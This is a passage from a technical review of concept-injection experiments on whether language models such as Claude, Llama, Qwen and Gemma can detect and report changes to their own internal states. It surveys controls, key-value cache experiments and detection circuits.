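Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's check for a general tendency to say "yes", with 15,000 injection trials per model on 20 unrelated questions. The models still answered "no" almost every time to most of the questions they had answered "no" to without injection. The main exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen said "yes" in 22.7% of trials.

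Plain factual questions are a weak control because they lack the unusual setting of the injection prompt, so the researchers wrote prompts with the same structure, in which a scientist announces that something strange will happen on half of the trials. One prompt was about whether Qwen could feel that it had hands, and another was about whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With an injection at layer 30 and a strength of 6, 29% of Qwen's coherent replies to the first prompt were affirmative. At the same setting, 16.3% of its coherent replies to the second were "yes", whereas all its replies were "no" without an injection.

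Claims of an injected thought were more common than these false claims, at 30 to 60% for the layers in question. Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of detection. The effect is much smaller than the original comparison with zero suggests, since a readiness to go along with odd claims in this format might account for about half of the reports. It is also unclear whether the rates can simply be subtracted. A model may find having an injected thought more plausible than having a pair of hands. If it does, an injection that made it generally more agreeable would produce more "yes" answers to the question about an injected thought.

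In a third kind of control, the researchers showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the injection test with another AI model and asked whether that model had received an injection. They steered only the model answering the question, which had no evidence of whether the other had been injected. For many of the layers where they steered it, the answering model reported an injection in the other model as often as in itself.

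The two rates differed at early layers. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated this gap as evidence that models had direct access to their own states, but they have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about another model was much longer than the original prompt. When they showed Qwen an equally long transcript and said it was a conversation with Qwen itself, reports of an injection at early layers fell to about the same level as those for the other model, so prompt length seemed to explain the gap. A shorter prompt about a model called "Chat" produced far more reports than the long one, though often still significantly fewer than Qwen made about itself.

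These results do not rule out an internal signal of abnormality, because a model that detects something odd might attribute it to whichever system the question is about. But such a signal would carry little or no information about whose processing was abnormal, and that is a large part of what a second-order representation should contain. Detecting an injected concept without identifying it is also compatible with the crude alarm that Singh and colleagues describe.

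Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with the account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. As they read it, people detect that something in their processing is unusual, then make up an explanation. The comparison seems to fit Qwen's answers about apples, but it relies on a thin sense of introspection, in which correctly reporting that something is different counts even if the rest of the report is invented.

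### Attempts on other models

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports 400 injection trials and 80 controls on one of the models that Lederman and Mahowald used. Under Lindsey's strict criteria, there were no successes and no false positives. Below a certain injection strength, Llama wrote coherent text that did not mention the concept, and above it, the concept appeared in nonsense such as long runs of the word "caps". The post's author suggests, with little confidence, that Lindsey's result depends on something in Anthropic's post-training.

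The choice of layer may be a simpler explanation. The failed replication injected concepts mainly at layer 84 of 126, to match the best position in Claude, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found Llama most sensitive at layer 30. At layer 80, it identified the concept correctly in only 0.7% of coherent replies, even with lenient grading. The failed replication also used only two concepts, love and capital letters, and a compressed version of the model, as its author acknowledges. It is good evidence that Lindsey's method does not transfer directly to Llama, but not good evidence that Llama never detects injections.

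*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made small models more likely to say "yes" to the question about injected thoughts and to a control question by almost exactly the same amount. A yes-or-no question therefore cannot measure detection in those models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* had models identify which of ten positions in a text received the injection, so a tendency to say "yes" would not improve their accuracy. All three models tested did better than the 10% expected from guessing. Replacing the token at one position with the concept's name, without an injection, left accuracy low, so detecting an unusual word does not alone explain the models' success.

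The results also depend on which models researchers can access. Lindsey ran the Claude experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% does not describe later models. Injecting a vector requires access to a model's activations, which the companies that make the leading models do not give to outsiders. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated several of the published experiments on a wide range of open models and calls the overall picture "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in those models, and that researchers inside the companies should now have to show that their models are different. According to Anthropic's more recent *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report some of its naturally occurring internal representations much better than others, which would allow researchers to study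 reports without first injecting a concept.

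## Tests of simpler explanations for detecting an injection

Researchers have used open models to test several rival explanations of Lindsey's result. Under all of these explanations, an injection can make a model say "yes" and even name the right concept, and under most of them the model can do so without noticing anything about its own state.

### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought while it read a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked whether it had detected one. They measured the gap between the scores of the two possible answers:

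g = score of "YES" − score of "NO"

Without an injection, g was −3.96, a strong preference for "NO". The researchers corrected for this by measuring how far each injection moved g from its usual value. With this correction, the model's accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at layer 0, compared with 50% by chance.

The same injections had almost the same effect on factual questions whose correct answer is "NO", like those in Lindsey's control. At the setting that gave 97.3% accuracy, g rose by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The high accuracy was therefore not evidence that the model had detected anything.

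A rise of 3.19 takes g from −3.96 to −0.77, which raises the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" from about 2% to 32%, so "NO" was still more likely. From layer 8 onwards, injections moved answers to both kinds of question slightly towards "NO" on average.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* used the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" and found the same match, but concluded that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. This seems mistaken, because if the model were responding to the injection as such, its answer about injected thoughts should move much more than its answer about arithmetic.

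Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks in which a push towards "YES" could not help the model. In the first, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6 (chance is 50%). For injections from layer 15 onwards, it averaged 47%.

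In the second task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time for injections at layer 2 (chance is 10%), but did no better than chance for injections at layer 11 or later.

Hahami and colleagues think late injections fail because the model needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer just after the injection shifted most towards the altered sentence. But the right answer emerged only gradually under the logit lens, with 28% accuracy at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. A simpler explanation may be that the late injections were too weak relative to the activations, since the researchers added vectors of the same length at every layer and activations usually grow longer with depth.

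These tasks are good evidence that a model can use information about where its activations have changed, and by how much. But the injection might shift the model's attention to the altered sentence and make it name that sentence whatever the question. Researchers could test this by asking an unrelated question, such as which sentence is most interesting, and checking whether the model still picks the altered one.

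### Answers that become less certain

A blog post called *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) extends the comparison with factual questions to 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts. Its "logit test" gives each model a score:

score = change in g for the detection question − change in g for the factual question

A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The average across models was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Individual scores ranged from 4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for Qwen 32B, with a small Llama model at 3.27 and OLMo 7B at −2.79, so the near-zero average doesn't show that every model lacks a signal. These scores are also hard to reconcile with an ability that emerges as models grow, since one of the smallest models had the highest score.

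The post's author proposes that injections make models less certain in general, by shrinking g towards zero. The model's most confident yes-or-no answers would then shift the most, each towards the opposite answer.

This could produce large positive or negative scores without any detection. Suppose an injection halves g for every question, and a model starts at −4 for the detection question and −8 for the factual one. The values become −2 and −4, which are shifts of 2 and 4, so the score is 2 − 4 = −2. If the starting values were swapped, the score would be +2.

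The same example shows a weakness in Lindsey's control, which counted how often Claude answered "yes" to unrelated questions. The probability of "yes" (relative to "no") rises from 1.8% to 11.9% for the detection question, but only from 0.03% to 1.8% for the factual one, even though g moved twice as far for the factual question. Counting "yes" answers can therefore miss a general shift toward "yes" when the model starts out very confident in "no" on the control question. To avoid this, researchers can compare changes in g, or choose control questions that start with about the same g as the detection question.

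The author tested the idea by reversing the questions. Models were asked, for example, whether this was a control trial with no injection, or whether the Earth is round. A general push towards "yes" should make "yes" more likely on the Earth question, while a loss of certainty should make it less likely. Qwen 8B, Qwen 235B and Gemma 27B moved clearly towards "no" on the factual questions, as expected from a loss of certainty. Gemma 1B and Mistral 123B moved towards "yes". On the control-trial question, Qwen 14B became more likely to say that there had been no injection when there had been one. The pattern was clearer for individual questions, where the starting value of g predicted most of the shift in both the original and the reversed versions.

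A loss of certainty can explain many weak shifts, but shrinking g towards zero can raise "yes" only to even odds. It can't by itself explain a model that reports most injections. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL 8B, which processes both images and text, reported 61% of injected concepts and made no false reports in 151 trials without an injection. Some further effect, either detection or a bias specific to the question, must have pushed it past even odds.

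### Naming the concept because steering continues

The entropy account needs a second step to explain how the model names the injected concept correctly. Once the model has said "yes", continued steering makes that concept a likely next word. The post's author calls this "concept leakage", and it is a case of causal bypassing.

The author injected one concept and asked whether the model detected a specific one, so the model did not have to name anything. For example, a model might receive the vector for "oceans" or "masquerades" and, in either case, be asked whether it detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. The author concludes that the models were responding to a disturbance in general. That is reasonable as a conclusion about content, but it does not rule out detection, because a model that had detected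 a disturbance without identifying it could also say "yes" in both cases.

A *Latent Introspection* co-author replied in the comments that the steering itself creates much of the noise, because the experiment leaves it on while the model answers. *Latent Introspection* injects a concept only while the model reads an earlier part of the conversation, then turns the steering off, so a correct name can't come from a vector that is still affecting the output.

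Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the explanation another way, by measuring how often steering alone makes a model name the concept. They showed each model an image and asked it to report what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. In the basic version, the image was plain grey, and they injected one of 150 concepts while the model wrote its answer. In 31.3% of trials, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection and named the exact concept without claiming to see it. The researchers then applied the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma named the concept in only 3.3% of these trials.

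Steering alone evidently does not produce the name under every prompt. But the comparison is imperfect, because a request for the first word that comes to mind may trigger a strong default, like the "apple" that Qwen gives when asked to name a word, and the vector would have to overcome it. A question about injected thoughts may make an odd word more likely. A better comparison would use several prompts that invite unusual words without mentioning the model's state.

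Gemma's result was unusual. Qwen3-VL 8B reported 61% of injections but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under steering alone. Two other Qwen models also did worse when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for a word.

### Noticing that something is odd

A model might detect that its activations are unusual without detecting that someone has changed them. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, the activations are unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered them, so no accuracy score can show which of the two a report tracks. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they called the "gaslight" condition. Just before describing the experiment, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This might make the model's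 state unusual, but only through text.

They first offered the models two answers, an injected thought or no intervention. Like Claude in Lindsey's experiments, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B rarely reported an injection in normal trials and reported a fair share of the real injections. But they also reported an injection in many of the gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern too, while Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention.

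This part of the test is hard to interpret because neither answer is right for a gaslight trial, where a prompt that tells a model what it is obsessed with does, in a sense, put a thought there. The version with three answers is fairer, since it lets the model say that someone has manipulated the text. In that version, Llama performed near chance and chose the answer for an activation intervention too often. Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that there had been no intervention, and Gemma also failed to tell the conditions apart. No prompt wording that worked with two answers also worked with three.

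Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success with two answers is compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity. That follows, but the results with three answers don't confirm that the models have this sensitivity. A model that noticed an irregularity without knowing its source should choose one of the two interventions, even if at random. Qwen instead chose "no intervention", which looks more like a preference for one option.

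The three-answer test is also flawed because the model could recognise the gaslight trials by reading the instruction in the prompt. It would then need only a general sense of oddness to tell the injected trials from the normal ones. Even a success would have shown little, and a failure may partly reflect confusion about the task.

The image experiments also test whether Gemma can distinguish a concept shown in an image from an injected one. Gemma often got this wrong. As Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues increased the injection from 10% to 40% of the activation's length, the share of trials in which Gemma reported seeing the concept in the blank image rose from 0% to 51%. When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma's reports of an injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and correct identification, counting near-synonyms, fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With a slightly different prompt and no injection,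 Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

Gemma's reports are therefore weak evidence of where a concept came from. But they also don't fit Singh and colleagues' explanation that the model merely detects overlong vectors. Random vectors of the same relative size never led Gemma to report an injection in 150 trials, while concept vectors did so in 44.7% of trials, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its length.

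A concept vector might still disrupt later processing more than a random vector of equal length, and the model might detect that disruption. Ferrara proposes controlling for this with random vectors that disrupt the output as much as the real intervention does. In Ferrara's own experiments, the eight models did no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007), so the control had little to explain. Ferrara also matched the disruption as intended for only one of the models. These models had at most 15 billion parameters, so the same test would be more informative on Gemma 3 27B or a larger model.

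Hahami and colleagues would accept most of the anomaly explanation. They hold that a model detects altered activations with the same general mechanisms it uses on ordinary text, but they still count this as partial introspection. They have a point about access, since nobody could tell from the prompt alone which trials had an injection. Singh and colleagues concede this and say the injection test meets the condition of privileged access by design. The remaining disagreement is over whether the model represents its state as its own, which neither a correct "yes" nor a mistake about the source can settle.

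### Trained denials

Many assistants learn in post-training to deny having inner states, and this could hide a real ability to detect an injection. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that their model almost always says "no" when they ask it plainly, although the injection moves the scores very slightly towards "yes".

Ferrara found a similar split between a model's answer and its confidence. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer in every usable trial, whether or not Ferrara had altered its computation, but it was less confident after an intervention. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. In two other tests, linear probes detected the intervention with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so a classifier could extract the information even when the models' answers did not reveal it.

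Neither result shows that the model is denying something it has noticed. The entropy account also predicts a slight move away from a confident "no", or a drop in confidence. The probes show that the intervention left a trace, which is expected because the experimenter put it there.

Denial training could also make it look as if a model detects injections. If the training makes "no" the default answer to any question about inner states, the model will make very few false reports. An injection that weakens this default would then produce a "yes" mainly in injected trials, even if the model noticed nothing. Questions about the shape of the Earth can't rule this out, because their answers don't depend on training in how an assistant describes itself. Questions about other states that assistants learn to deny, such as hunger or physical pain, would be better controls. Lederman and Mahowald's question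 about whether Qwen could feel its hands comes close to this, and it drew many false claims.

Researchers can test between the two possibilities by weakening the denials in some other way. If the denials hide an ability to detect injections, correct reports should rise much more than false ones. If an injection merely disrupts the denials, false reports should rise too, and the difference between injected and normal trials should shrink.

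In a December 2026 piece for Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, Shiller also examined how correct reports relate to these denials. Shiller thinks explanations that don't involve introspection account for enough of the evidence to undermine the general case for introspection in language models, though definitive conclusions are not yet possible.

That judgement depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. Shiller assumes that current methods of training language models shouldn't be expected to produce introspection. On that assumption, an explanation without introspection is preferable whenever it fits the data about as well. Someone who thinks that tracking its own processing would help a model predict text might weigh the same results differently. Both could agree that researchers at the leading companies should run these controls on their own models, which Shiller considers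 the most plausible candidates for introspection. Tests on open models can show that a control is necessary, as they did with Llama 3.1 8B for yes-or-no questions, but they can't show whether Claude would pass it.

### The explanations and their controls

The results in this table come from different models, so a control that one model passed may still explain another model's reports.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control | Result so far |
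|---|---|---|---|
| A general push towards "yes" | Unrelated questions shift as much as the detection question | Compare the shifts on factual questions, or ask which sentence was altered | Accounts for yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B, which can still locate injections and compare their strength |
| Less certain answers | Confident answers move towards even odds in both directions | Reverse the questions so that the correct answer is "yes" | Fits most shifts in 14 open models, with exceptions; can't explain "yes" in most injected trials |
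| Continued steering supplies the name | The concept appears equally often when nobody asks about injected thoughts | Steer without asking about thoughts, or stop steering before the answer | Could explain correct names in several models; Gemma 3 27B named far more concepts when asked about thoughts |
| General detection of anomalies | The model confuses injections with other causes of an unusual state | Add trials that manipulate the prompt, or show an unrelated image | Open models often confuse the sources; random vectors of equal length did not trigger reports in Gemma |
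| Trained denials hide an ability | Weaker denials raise correct reports more than false ones | Weaken the denials and compare both rates | Scores and confidence sometimes shift when the answer does not, but less certain answers could cause this |
| Disrupted denials mimic detection | Injections also produce false claims about other denied states | Ask about hunger, pain or a body during injections | Qwen made false claims about having hands, though less often than about injected thoughts |

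## Whether models can consult their earlier internal states

In most injection experiments, the vector is still active while the model answers, so the model is reporting on its present state. People can also report what they were thinking a minute ago. A transformer could do the same only if a record of its earlier processing remained in the text or the key-value cache.

### What a transformer can remember

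*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes the cache of earlier keys and values as a form of working memory. In ordinary use, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache, and random sampling affects it only through the tokens the model emits.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, use this fact to explain why ChatGPT's voice mode fails at a guessing game. They asked it to choose a secret five-digit number and score their guesses. In all five games, it claimed to have chosen one, then gave scores that no single number could satisfy. At the end, it either named a number inconsistent with most of its scores or said it had forgotten the number.

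They conclude that a number the model never writes down leaves no trace. That is true if the choice is random, but a network could also compute the number deterministically from the prompt and store it in the cache. Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar with topics. They sampled 50 answers from Llama 3.1 70B to each of a set of open requests, such as "Think of a food". The chat version's answers were concentrated on a few topics far more than the base model's were, so the prompt had largely determined the topic before the first word of the answer.

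When a model that caches its earlier internal states says what it was going to write about, it may be using the cache or rereading the question and working out the answer again. Its report is interesting only if it uses information from the cache that the text does not show. Cached states can carry such information. In *MEMENTO* (2026), models summarise blocks of their own reasoning, and later tokens can attend to the summaries but not to the original blocks. Recomputing the cache from the prompt and summaries alone left the text unchanged but lowered performance by 15 percentage points.

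The key-value cache cannot record who wrote a word, because the same text produces the same activations. At most, the cache can hold information about how likely the model was to produce that word.

### Disowning a planted word

Lindsey tested for this kind of memory by writing one of Claude's replies for it. The prompt showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually called it an accident.

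Lindsey then repeated the conversation, adding the vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence before the planted reply. This time, the model often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason why it had come to mind. In one case, it called its own explanation bizarre and withdrew the claim, but Lindsey still counted this as an acceptance.

The full experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Another model judged whether each reply disowned the word, and the share that did was the "apology rate". Injecting the matching concept lowered this rate more than injecting an unrelated concept, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the effect. Adding the matching concept only to the later question, after the planted word, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly during an injection.

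Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in apologies, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. The smaller drops are weak evidence because Lindsey reported each model's largest drop across all the layers and strengths tested. If a model apologised in 90% of trials regardless of the injection, the largest drop among several dozen comparisons of 50 trials each could easily reach ten percentage points by chance.

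In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer two thirds of the way through, which was best for detecting injected thoughts, had no effect here. Lindsey takes this to suggest that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

### A remembered intention or a check of fit

Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word planted in its reply with its cached predictions of what it would output. An attention head could do this if its query represented the planted word and its keys represented the predicted one.

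But the injection also changes what the sentence seems to be about. If the activations on a sentence about a painting carry the concept of bread, then "bread" fits the sentence better, and a model that checks only for fit would accept it. The controls do not rule this out, because injecting an unrelated concept would not make "bread" fit, and injecting after the planted word would leave the sentence unchanged. The model's ability to copy the sentence shows that the words survived the injection, but their meaning may still have changed.

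Models can also notice planted text from clues in the text itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' answers to harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. When the inserted text argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model identified it in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted, and never flagged its own text. The main cue was a mismatch in style. In longer transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. Such clues cannot explain the effect of Lindsey's injections, which left the text unchanged, but they could explain why a model disowns a planted word before any injection.

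Asvin G. and Lindsey came closer to isolating the cache. They paired open requests with specific ones, such as "Think of a food" with "Describe haggis". They asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a request and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In one test, the model freely answered the open request and correctly reported that nobody had. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values for the open request with those from the paired specific request. In all eight subject areas, this swap could make the model falsely report that someone else had written the start of its answer.

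The reverse swap also worked. The researchers planted an opening about haggis after "Think of a food", which made the model report that the opening was planted, then swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis". Across five subject areas, the swap lowered the probability of such a report from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, so the activations on the answer could not have changed. This rules out an explanation that Lindsey's experiment leaves open, namely that the injection makes the planted word less surprising when the model first reads it. Llama evidently uses the cached request when it gives its verdict.

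The cached request contains what the user asked as well as an intention. After the swap, the model has in effect been asked to "Describe haggis", so an answer about pizza no longer fits the request. To separate the intention from the request, researchers would have to find the part of the cache that favours a topic and change only that, leaving the request as "Think of a food". If the model then denied intending an answer it had produced without intervention, the better explanation would be that it was drawing on a stored leaning towards a topic.

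### Telling injected thoughts from text

An injection might simply make a model misread its input. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept on the tokens of a sentence and asked the model either to name the word it thought about while reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence.

For the first instruction, another model chose which of ten words was closest to the answer, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, the answer had to contain the exact sentence. Lindsey counted a sentence-concept pair as a success only when the model passed both tests on it. Over 50 pairs, at the best layer and strength for each model, all the Claude models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was again about two thirds of the way through.

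The injection covered only the sentence, so the concept had to reach the answer through the cache. The model also distinguished the concept from the words at the same positions. Lindsey does not find this surprising, since middle and late layers are known to hold more abstract information than the words. One set of attention heads could retrieve the words from early layers and another could retrieve the concept from later ones, with the instruction determining which set is active. This would require the network to connect the word "think" with the right heads, but not to represent the concept as its own thought.

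The result was also sensitive to wording. The Opus models performed substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately, so Lindsey treats the result as proof that the ability exists, but not as evidence that it is general.

### Steering that stops before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues used the same idea to test whether a model could tell that an injection had happened at all. They added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector, kept the cache, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

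The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word, rather than sampling answers, so that they could detect very small changes. With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so sampled answers would almost always be denials. They then added a document explaining how the cache carries information forward, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this addition, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The document thus raised the false positive rate by 0.6 points and the rate of correct reports by almost 40 points.

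The logit lens showed a stronger signal inside the network. It appeared around layer 48, well after the injected layers, and peaked between layers 58 and 62. With the document in the prompt, "yes" approached 100% in those peak layers in injected trials, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in two much larger models, although they kept steering the models during the answer. When those models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value.

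This does not necessarily mean that the last layers suppress a true report. An intermediate reading is not a finished answer, and later layers may be incorporating other information. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the cause could be post-training, patterns learned in pretraining, or a cautious default for unfamiliar questions, but they tested none of these explanations.

Accurate information does not always help, either. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates with and without an injection) of 68% without the document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler of the same length in its place. The accurate description and the document together gave 70%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the false positive rate rose to 97%.

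### How much the cache reveals about the concept

The researchers also tested whether the network carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. They showed the model a numbered list in random order and used the logit lens to read the probability of each number. They summarised the results as mutual information, the amount by which the concept chosen (j) reduces uncertainty about the concept injected (i):

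I = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))]

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts with certainty takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. With the accurate description and the document, the reading at layer 62 gave 1.05 bits, up from 0.61 without the document. That leaves 2.12 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about 4.3 equally likely concepts (2^2.12).

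This average hides large differences between concepts. The last column of the table gives the average probability of each choice across all nine injections.

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
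| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On average, the model gave the right concept a probability of about 30%, compared with 11% by chance. Three quarters of the total went to programming and truth. Consistent mistakes also raise mutual information, so 1 bit does not correspond to a particular accuracy.

### Recognised, or only made more likely?

Lederman and Mahowald object that this experiment does not distinguish recognising a concept from simply becoming more likely to output it. If the first exchange leaves traces of love in the cache, the model may pick "love" from the list without detecting that anyone inserted the concept.

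Kulveit and colleagues controlled for simpler versions of this objection. The answer was a number in a shuffled list, so a tendency to produce the word "love" would not select it. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. On factual questions with obvious answers, that probability changed by less than 0.2 points.

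Like Lindsey's factual questions, that last control can miss a general shift towards "yes". The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80, but the same multiplication would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%. Answers to questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions they moved more than answers to the question about injections, though not with the accurate document.

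This evidence doesn't rule out that the injected concept simply persists in the cache, as the researchers accept. They claim only that the model's responses carry information about whether an injection happened and which concept it involved, not that the model monitors its own states. One of their results favours the simpler account. Mutual information was highest, at 1.66 bits, under a prompt where the model detected injections only at chance, so the network can carry the concept forward even when its answer doesn't reveal that an injection happened.

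In a summary of the work, vgel and colleagues describe the cache as a hidden state that persists within a conversation. The experiment supports this, but it used a cache that the unaltered network could not have produced from the text. Recomputing the cache would have erased the injection.

In a preliminary test, Kulveit and colleagues used a state that a network had produced by itself. They fed the first exchange to a version of Qwen that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, then gave its cache to the original model. The original model's probability of reporting an intervention rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Its probability of answering "yes" to ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, rose by 11.9 points, so they do not interpret the result as detection.

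## The circuits that detect an injection

Experiments that inject a concept and record the model's answer don't show how the model gets from one to the other. Lindsey suggested that a model might have a mechanism that reacts when activations are unusual for their context, but did not trace one. Two groups have since searched open models for the components involved. Both found that the model answers by default that nothing happened, and that an injection has to overcome this default.

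### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They used Lindsey's method to make vectors for 500 concepts, injected them at layer 37 of 62 and ran 100 trials per concept. Another language model judged whether each reply contained a coherent claim of noticing an injected thought.

Gemma reported 38.2% of the injections on average, but it reported 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It reported garlic in every trial and trees in 97%, but never silk, mirrors or irony. It tended to report vivid, concrete things most often, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns, so the two models seem to be sensitive to different vectors.

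Gemma made no false reports in trials without an injection, but this result depends on the trial numbers used in the prompt. The researchers used only 1 to 10, and some other numbers caused false reports even without an injection. "Trial 30", for example, reliably made Gemma claim to detect a thought about apples.

### Is there a single "yes" direction?

In the simplest possible circuit, some concept vectors would happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They took the difference between the two groups' average vectors, scaled it to length 1 and called it d. Each concept vector v then has a part along d and a remainder r:

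v = (v · d) d + r

They replaced one of the two parts with the same part from a random concept in the other group. The table gives the detection rates.

| Concepts | Original vector | Part along d swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts mattered about equally. If only d had mattered, the first swap would have exchanged the two groups' rates and the second would have changed nothing. Because another direction might have done better than d, the researchers repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection in a regression. Swapping the remainder then had an even larger effect, lowering the first group's rate from 65.3% to 31.6%.

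The part along d may have little to do with detecting an injection. Under the logit lens, d favours words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous". Steering along it in ordinary conversations made Gemma's replies more assertive and less cautious. Some concepts may therefore produce more reports partly because their vectors make the model's replies more assertive.

A second test used differences between concept vectors. Suppose the model reports an injection x whenever w · x exceeds some positive threshold, where w is a fixed direction. It could then detect a − b or b − a, but not both, because

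w · (b − a) = −w · (a − b)

Both differences between two concept vectors (A − B and B − A) triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of usually detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected ones. A fixed linear push towards "yes" cannot produce this pattern. A mechanism that responds to movement in either direction could. A general loss of certainty could also produce it up to a point, because it weakens a confident "no" whichever way the activations move. The mechanism would have to be more sensitive in some directions than others, since a vector's length barely predicted whether Gemma detected it (correlation −0.15).

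### Features that say "no" until something silences them

To find which components detect an injection, the researchers replaced the output of one block at a time with its average output from runs without an injection. Doing this to attention blocks had little effect. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This block was also the only one whose output significantly raised detection when they copied it from an injected run into a normal one.

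They then used transcoders to split the feed-forward blocks into features, and selected the 200 that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes" as the answer, which they call gates. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate is active just before emphatic refusals such as "a resounding NO". In the experiment, it is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active whether the researchers add or subtract a concept vector.

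Resetting the gates during an injection to their values without one reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse experiment, copying the gates' injected values into runs without an injection made Gemma falsely report one in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect in either experiment. A positive report therefore seems to depend more on suppressing the "No" response than on promoting "Yes".

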